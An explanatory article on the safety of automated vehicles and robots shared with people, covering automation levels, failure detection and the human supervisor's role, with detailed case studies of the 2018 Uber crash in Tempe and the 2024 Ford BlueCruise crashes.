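# Safety when people share control or space with learned robots and vehicles

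## How people share control and space with learned machines

Cars, robot arms and humanoid robots increasingly run on machine learning, in which engineers fit software to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Learned perception identifies objects, people and free space from the signals of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Learned planning, also called a learned policy, chooses the machine's next movements, sometimes directly from the sensor signals. Nearly all of these machines still involve people, either because the machine requires human help or because people are in its path.

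How a machine's failure affects a person depends on that person's role. A supervisor watches the machine as it drives or works and steps in when they judge it necessary. A fallback may look away but must resume control when the machine signals. A co-worker does their own job within the robot's reach. A bystander, such as a pedestrian at a crossing, has not agreed to take part, has had no training and usually doesn't know what software the approaching machine runs. The same person can hold several of these roles. A driver who supervises the car in town may be its fallback on the motorway and a bystander to other cars after parking.

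The supervisor and the fallback have controls in front of them, so their safety depends on the hand-over of control between machine and person. The safety of co-workers and bystanders depends mostly on whether the machine detects them and, if it does not, on how hard it can hit them.

### Who must notice a failure, and who must act on it

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for road vehicles. This engineering society's levels of automation appear in most laws and advertisements about automated cars. The levels run from 0 to 5, and three of them matter here.

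At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road throughout. The system recognises only some objects and events, so the driver has to watch for the rest. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, includes "detecting hazards and automation failures" among the driver's duties. Level 2 systems are not guaranteed to warn the driver of either.

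At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car does all of the driving in set conditions, and the driver may stop supervising. The car must recognise when it has failed or is about to leave those conditions, and then issue a takeover request, the signal that the driver has to resume driving. SAE International expects the car to keep driving for at least several seconds after the request, a period known as the driver's time budget. While the car is driving, the driver has to be "receptive" but does not have to monitor it. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been watching it. A receptive driver is also expected to notice a few problems without a takeover request. For example, if a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the driver should feel it and take over.

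At Level 4 (driverless), the car itself detects a failure and responds with a minimal risk manoeuvre that ends in a stable stop. It may stop in its own lane, which is not always safe, or pull out of traffic first. Anyone on board is a passenger and may be asleep.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who must notice a failure | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Driver | Driver | Driver, at once |
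| 3 | Car | Car (driver too, if the fault is evident, such as a burst tyre) | Driver, within the time budget |
| 4 | Car | Car | Car, by a minimal risk manoeuvre |

These duties hold only inside the system's operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. SAE International's examples include a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather and with good lane markings, and a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Level 3 and 4 systems must detect the limits of their domain and not operate outside it. Level 2 systems do not have to do this, so the driver must judge both whether the road is suitable and whether the car is handling it.

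SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as grades of quality. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intent, and no test can establish it. A Level 3 driver who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as the fallback. A prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, much as a driver supervises a Level 2 car. The level therefore specifies who is supposed to notice a failure, but not how likely they are to notice it.

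The scheme is also limited to people who use the vehicle. SAE International lists five human roles (driver, passenger, fallback-ready user, dispatcher and remote assistant), none of which applies to a pedestrian. The scheme does not cover robot arms or humanoids, though one can still ask of any robot who has to notice its failure and who has to act.

### From sensing to motion

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, sets out the conventional design as five steps. Take a courier stepping off a kerb in front of a car:

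1. Sensing: the cameras record an image, the lidar measures distances and the radar measures speed.
2. Perception: software groups those signals into an object, labels it "pedestrian" and gives it a position.
3. Prediction: software estimates where the courier will be over the next few seconds.
4. Planning: software picks a path and speed for the car, here slowing down and leaving room.
5. Control: software converts the plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

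A robot arm that packs boxes beside a worker can follow the same sequence, with the worker's hand in place of the courier and joint motors in place of brakes.

Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so an error in one step affects the steps after it. If perception labels the courier as a signpost, prediction will have the signpost stay where it is, the planner will treat the lane as clear, and the controller will carry out the plan accurately. The plan will be based on the wrong label even though four of the five steps worked properly. Kapse makes the same point with a misclassified traffic light. He adds that information gets lost between steps, since an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. The advantage of separate steps is that engineers can inspect each one's output to find which went wrong.

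An end-to-end model merges the steps into one network, or several joined ones, trained to go from sensor signals to a driving output. An early example is ALVINN, a research vehicle from 1989, which fed a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarse laser range image through 29 intermediate units to an output that set how sharply to turn. Engineers usually train such a model by imitation, adjusting the network until its output matches what a human driver did. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe the characteristic weakness of this method. A small deviation from the human's path puts the car in a situation that is rare in the training data, where the model does worse and deviates further. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those it meets in use. Guan and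 colleagues also note that when all the parts have been optimised together, it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure.

Most current systems fall between these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in the company's driverless taxis. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar signals to detect objects. A slower vision-language model, which handles images together with text, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. Waymo trains all three networks together, passing error signals back from the third to the first two. A Waymo researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* therefore treats "end-to-end"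 as a training method compatible with separate modules.

Companies disagree about how much separation safety requires. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software said that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems can be safe enough. Waymo's view is backed by more than 200 million driverless miles, but Axios pointed out that the company also has a commercial interest in standards that favour long experience. Understanding AI suggested that the differences are probably smaller than either camp admits, since Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert" subsystem.

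The vision-language-action model is the robotics counterpart of the end-to-end driving model. It is a policy that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements.

### Wrong with nothing broken

A learned component produces an output for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The output can be wrong even when the sensor is clean, the processor works and the program has no ordinary bugs, so a self-test would not detect the error.

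Traditional safety engineering for cars protects against faults, such as a severed cable, a corrupted memory cell or a coding error. This is called functional safety, and it is the subject of the standard ISO 26262. It assumes that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the cases where that assumption fails. It defines its subject as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification or limits in performance, and leaves faults to ISO 26262.

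One of the standard's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, even though every part worked as designed. ISO (2022) calls the circumstance that led to the misreading the triggering condition, and the system's limited accuracy the insufficiency that it activated. A second identical camera running the same model protects against a camera failure but may not prevent this error, because both cameras may well misread the same sign.

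The ISO standard treats foreseeable human behaviour, such as a driver not paying attention in a Level 2 car, as part of the safety problem. In its worked example, harm occurs only if the car steers a wrong path, the driver is not watching, and the camera that should detect the driver's inattention misses it, all at the same time. Engineers can work directly on the steering error and the camera's failure. The standard does not set a single acceptable accident rate for all systems, but it shows how developers might derive a criterion from traffic statistics. It applies only to road vehicles, though a robot arm can fail in the same way, for example by mistaking a sleeve for packaging.

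### Failure detection as a threshold

If a self-test cannot find these errors, they have to be detected another way. Failure detection means recognising during operation that the machine has failed, is about to fail or is outside the conditions it can handle. In many designs, a monitor scores, for instance, how uncertain the model is or how unfamiliar the scene looks, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The car then asks the driver to take over, or the robot stops.

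Suppose a robot does 1,000 jobs, 20 of which will go wrong, and a monitor scores each job's risk from 0 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Alarm when the score exceeds | Failures caught (of 20) | Missed failures | False alarms (of 980 good jobs) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 15 | 5 | 49 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 62% |

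Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 removes nearly all the false alarms but increases missed failures from 1 to 12. Only a better score can reduce both, because some good jobs currently score higher than some bad ones. The last column matters to the person who receives the alarms. Failures are rare, so even the monitor that catches 19 out of 20 raises about ten false alarms for every correct one, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually wrong.

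Guan and colleagues describe the same dilemma in driving. A monitor that is too conservative makes the car freeze or crawl, and one that is too permissive filters out too little. They also note that uncertainty scores can be poorly calibrated under distribution shift. The monitor is then least reliable in unfamiliar scenes, where the model most needs checking, and a threshold tuned on familiar scenes may miss far more than the table suggests.

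### The person left to rescue the machine

The human has to catch what the monitor misses, at least at Level 2. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is a poor arrangement. She was writing about industrial plants where automatic control ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong, and she also used some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She first argues that operators lose their skill at controlling a process when they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An expert who has spent months watching the automatic controls may have become a novice again. Operators are also asked to take over when the process is already misbehaving, which demands more skill than usual.

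An operator who has to take over suddenly also acts on very little information. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators do not check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. An automatic system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A perception model that gives a wrong output with high confidence does not meet that requirement.

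As a machine improves, the person who has to take over from it becomes less practised and less watchful. Although Lisanne Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training its operators, car buyers seldom receive any training.

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument built on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to driving. A motorway offers more to look at than a control panel, and most drivers still get regular practice at driving by hand. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist. Driving is harder in one respect because there is less time to intervene, as a car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second. Bainbridge thought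 manual intervention workable where a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the plant.

The decline in watchfulness is now called automation complacency. Even reasonably careful drivers can develop it, because a driver whose car has handled a thousand motorway trips has good evidence that it will handle the next one, and looking away usually has no consequences. The usual countermeasure is a driver monitoring system, which uses cameras or steering sensors to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. SAE International considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3, since a Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop whether or not anyone is watching.

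## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a misclassified pedestrian and an inattentive operator

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with an automated test car. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with sensors and driving software by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber operator supervising it, was alone in the car and spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down.

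The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cabin video. Uber was aiming for Level 4 automation, but the software was unfinished, so Vasquez, the operator, had much the same duties as a Level 2 driver.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg started crossing from the central median, to the car's left. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross two left-turn lanes that were beginning to form, and then the left through lane. The radar first detected her when she was about 10 feet from the median kerb and the car was about 350 feet away.

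| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Static or along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
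| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The car slowed slightly before the alert for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to Herzberg. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. She began to steer left 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

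### Why the software predicted no collision

The car logged no sensor or system fault during the trip. It had Herzberg in view for 5.6 seconds and kept predicting the wrong path for her.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, the software predicted an object's path from its goal, which depended on its label, and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The software gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary.

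Whenever the label changed, the software dropped the tracking history and treated the object as new. A single position gives no direction or speed, so a change of label usually reset Herzberg's predicted path to "static". When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software used the goal it assigned to such objects and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the car, although she was walking across that lane.

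Keeping the history of Herzberg's positions would have helped, because it would have shown her moving steadily sideways. It might not have been enough, since the software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it consistently labelled that person a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

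Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Their training included closed-course exercises with motorised dummies, to practise watching for people crossing away from crosswalks. But Uber had not built such crossings into the software's predictions.

### Action suppression

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that Herzberg was fully in the car's path. Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or increase the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³ to avoid a collision. In an emergency, a feature called action suppression withheld braking for one second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car did not signal to the operator that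 the second had begun.

The car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Herzberg's case, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

Uber told investigators that it had added action suppression because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. In the previous 18 months, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars in 25 of the 37 recorded crashes and incidents, although the NTSB does not attribute these to false braking. Uber had accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it relied on the operator to catch what the software missed.

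The one-second delay in braking probably mattered less than it seems. By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum that Uber allowed, so braking immediately would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35 mph. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph. The more serious failure came earlier, during the four seconds in which the software tracked Herzberg but predicted no collision.

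### The factory braking that Uber switched off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

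After the crash, Volvo simulated it with the factory systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the 20 runs the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than the system's stated limit of 43 mph for pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with an XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

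### One operator instead of two

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road from the driver's seat and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both jobs to the driver in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that could log an event in one or two taps. The company told investigators the change let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Vasquez began training as the second person and switched to the single-operator role on 25 October.

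Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. On this trip, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the previous loop. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip.

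Uber prohibited phone use at the wheel. True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage that showed a driver looking down at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with so few checks, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber's automated driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as its safety manager.

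### The dispute over blame

The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

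The case against the operator depends on whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. She appears in the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but the video made the road look much darker than it was. In a police reenactment under the same lighting, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the crash site.

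Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of Driverless Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticised the prosecutors for leaving out her employer, the carmaker and the designer of the road. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

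Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) gives both sides' arguments at that hearing. The defence said Uber should share the blame, and that a crash was bound to happen once the company put Vasquez in the car without a second employee. Her lawyers also said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told federal investigators that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

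*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The technology then appears faultless. Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where the control room gave operators misleading information about the level of cooling water, and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where the pilots had to take over suddenly after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. News coverage of both accidents concentrated on human error. Elish noticed the same tendency in Tempe, where the police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

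Tempe is a less clear-cut example than either of those. The Air France pilots were trying to control their aircraft and misunderstood what it was doing. Vasquez had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and according to investigators she was streaming television against company policy. One could fairly reply that watching the road was her job, and that nothing about the car prevented her from doing it in the last seconds before the crash.

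That reply is less convincing as a defence of Uber's arrangement. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and her job was to stay alert, alone and at night, for a failure that almost never came. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that the federal investigation described a loss of vigilance as inevitable and then named the person who lost it as the probable cause. The NTSB wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and the 18 operators Uber had already caught suggest that Vasquez's behaviour was not unusual. The criminal case dealt only with her neglect of a task she could have done that night, and not with Uber's decision to make that task its last line of defence when some operators were bound to neglect it.

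### What test programmes changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there a week later. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then the software kept an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and it treated crossing mid-block as a possible goal for a pedestrian. Uber had removed action suppression and allowed hard braking even when it would only reduce the severity of an impact. It had also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

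Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the revised software and reported that the car would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time to avoid her. The company also said that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, although its experience at 25 mph is weak evidence of what would happen at 45 mph.

Each car again carried two people. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in that seat to four hours per shift and set up a safety department separate from the development team. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

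The crash also influenced Pennsylvania's testing guidance of July 2018. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single operator. Developers did not have to apply for a permit, but all six testing there applied, and by late 2019 all six were using two operators. Arizona had not changed its rules by then, so other companies could still test there as Uber had. NTSB urged the state to require developers to submit a plan for managing operator inattention before it let them test. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make safety self-assessments compulsory. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator on board.

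## Ford BlueCruise, 2024: two fatal crashes that driver monitoring did not prevent

After the crash in Tempe, Uber fitted its test cars with a camera system that sounded a chime when the person at the wheel looked away. Ford has sold cars with a comparable camera since 2021 as part of BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on mapped highways. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, and three people died. The camera was working in both cars, and the software rated the driver as attentive in the five seconds before each crash.

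The NTSB investigated the crashes together and published its report in March 2026. As in Tempe, it named the inattention of the person supervising the system as the probable cause. It also examined why driver monitoring had failed to catch that inattention twice in nine days.

### How the monitor works

BlueCruise keeps the car in its lane, holds the speed the driver sets and slows for traffic ahead. Its hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings. Ford restricts the hands-free mode to approved highways with entrance and exit ramps, at speeds up to 80 mph. In that mode the car does not check for a hand on the wheel, so it relies on a camera on top of the steering column for evidence that the driver is supervising.

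The camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and the software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument cluster, the central touchscreen, a side window or a footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive. When the driver's gaze leaves it, a timer starts. If the driver doesn't look back, the car responds in stages:

1. After 5 seconds, it displays a warning in the instrument cluster and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the cluster, it shows the visual warning alone and adds the chime 3 seconds later.
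2. The sound becomes continuous, and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. The car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can see the lane markings and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops completely if it cannot see the markings.

This is a sensible response to a driver absorbed in a phone on their lap. It does much less about one who keeps looking up, because a 0.2-second glance at the windscreen normally resets the timer. A driver could look at the touchscreen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for the whole journey without getting a warning. They would be looking away 96% of the time, and at 75 mph the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away.

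### San Antonio: one second of road in the last five

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, while its driver followed navigation directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment.

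The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Mach-E's speed. Shortly before, another driver had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The Mach-E hit it at 74.7 mph without braking or steering, killing the Honda's driver.

The monitor had warned the Mach-E's driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds, he alternated between looking at the touchscreen (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). The glances at the road in this NTSB list add up to 1 second, but elsewhere the NTSB gives the total as 0.4 seconds. Each glance at the road reset the monitor's timer for looking away, so it never got past 1.6 seconds. The software rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

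People can spot a hazard in a 0.4-second glance, but mostly when they expect one. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, people watched very short clips of driving scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard, and missed obvious hazards 57% of the time. Drivers on an almost empty highway at night similarly expect few hazards. In a simulator study, drivers also responded to hazards more slowly after longer looks inside the car, taking about 2 seconds after looks of more than 1.6 seconds and about 1.5 seconds after looks shorter than 1.1 seconds.

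The driver's last three looks at the touchscreen each lasted 2 seconds or less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, recommends that companies design in-car screens so that single glances last no more than 2 seconds. A rule based on that limit would not have identified him as distracted. The danger came from the pattern of glances, which Ford's software did not measure.

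### Philadelphia: a phone in line with the road

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Mach-E travelling at 72 mph hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both stopped drivers died, one while standing in the road and the other while getting out of his car.

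The monitor had warned the Mach-E's driver once, 26 seconds before impact. Throughout the last 5 seconds, it recorded her gaze as on the windscreen and rated her as attentive with high confidence. However, a picture the same camera saved 2 seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open and her left hand around a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

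In November 2024, investigators tested whether the monitor could tell the difference. They sat a man in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility, adjusted the seat and wheel to match the saved picture, and had him hold a phone where the object had been. He looked at a series of targets while the investigators read off the zone the software assigned.

| Where the test driver looked | Zone assigned |
|---|---|
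| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Markers low on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments, with one result that flickered between zones |

The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, which is the same whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in line with it.

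The test used only one driver, who was 3 inches taller than the woman in the crash. It established that the monitor would have missed her using a phone, but not that she was using one. Her call records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone, so the NTSB says only that she was likely using it.

The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Ford's camera system checks only for distraction. Ford's separate drowsiness detector relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering. A drunk driver who faces the road with open eyes and isn't using a phone would not trigger the camera system, so better phone detection alone might not have saved the two men. Newsday reported that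 the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

Her speed also shortened the time she had to react. The Elantra would have been visible for at least 524 feet on the curve, which is about 5 seconds at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at the posted 45 mph. She may have had less time than that, because a car in front of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles until it swerved around them.

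The Mach-E could read speed limits and adjust its cruising speed to them, but Ford did not require drivers to use this function with BlueCruise. Ford also let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the limit, so the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph even with the function on. The NTSB listed this arrangement as a contributing cause.

### Why neither car braked

Ford designed the Mach-E's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling faster than 65 mph. "Stationary" has a narrow meaning here. It covers vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the rule does not apply to a car that the sensors have followed as it brakes to a halt. (Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, gives the threshold as 62 mph.)

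Ford's reason was the risk of false alarms. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up bridges, overpasses and road signs, which can look like stopped cars. Ford told the NTSB that the chance of selecting the wrong target increases with distance, and a fast-moving car has to select its targets from further away. Braking hard for a bridge could cause a crash with the vehicle behind. Uber had also limited automatic braking in its Tempe test car to reduce false alarms.

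Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and has no such cut-off for vehicles. It combines radar and camera data and brakes only at confidence level 5 on a scale of 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the combined signal first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, at confidence level 0. The camera system never identified a threat. The software requested a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react. In San Antonio, emergency braking was switched on but never activated, and the recorder that might have shown why saved no data.

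Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake for it at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual, however, said that emergency braking could detect vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though it warned that the system might perform worse at night. The manual did not mention that, above 65 mph, the cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles.

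A driver travelling hands-free at night between 65 and 80 mph was therefore almost the only protection against hitting a stopped car. The manual told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but the software enforcing that instruction accepted as little as 0.2 seconds of looking at the road in every 5 seconds.

The Mach-E had done well in published tests of emergency braking, but the tests at the time that used a stopped vehicle only went up to 25 mph in the United States and about 50 mph in Europe. A new federal standard will require most new cars from September 2029 to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to start braking at up to 90 mph, including at night.

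Even braking too late to avoid a crash would help. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data that the NTSB used, reducing the impact speed from 74 to 39 mph lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

### Ford's defence

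Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The company has repeatedly said that BlueCruise is not a crash avoidance system and does not replace the driver's attention, according to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*.

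Ford can reasonably argue that the drivers bear responsibility. The San Antonio driver had owned his car since it was new, had driven it almost 12,000 miles and appeared to understand what BlueCruise could do, yet he ignored the substance of two warnings within half a minute. The Philadelphia driver was drunk and driving 27 mph over the limit, which would have been dangerous in any car.

The absence of a defect is a weaker argument. ISO 21448, the safety standard for functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, treats foreseeable inattention as part of the design problem. The 0.2-second reset, the 65 mph cut-off and the 20 mph speed tolerance all worked as Ford intended, and the NTSB objects to those design choices.

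Ford also knew before the launch that drivers misread such systems. According to Jacobs, 80% of participants in an early Ford trial, which used General Motors' rival system, missed critical cues when the automation switched off. A quarter thought the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford redesigned its displays and warnings in response, which may have reduced confusion. But the San Antonio crash involved an experienced user, and the problem there looks much more like automation complacency than confusion.

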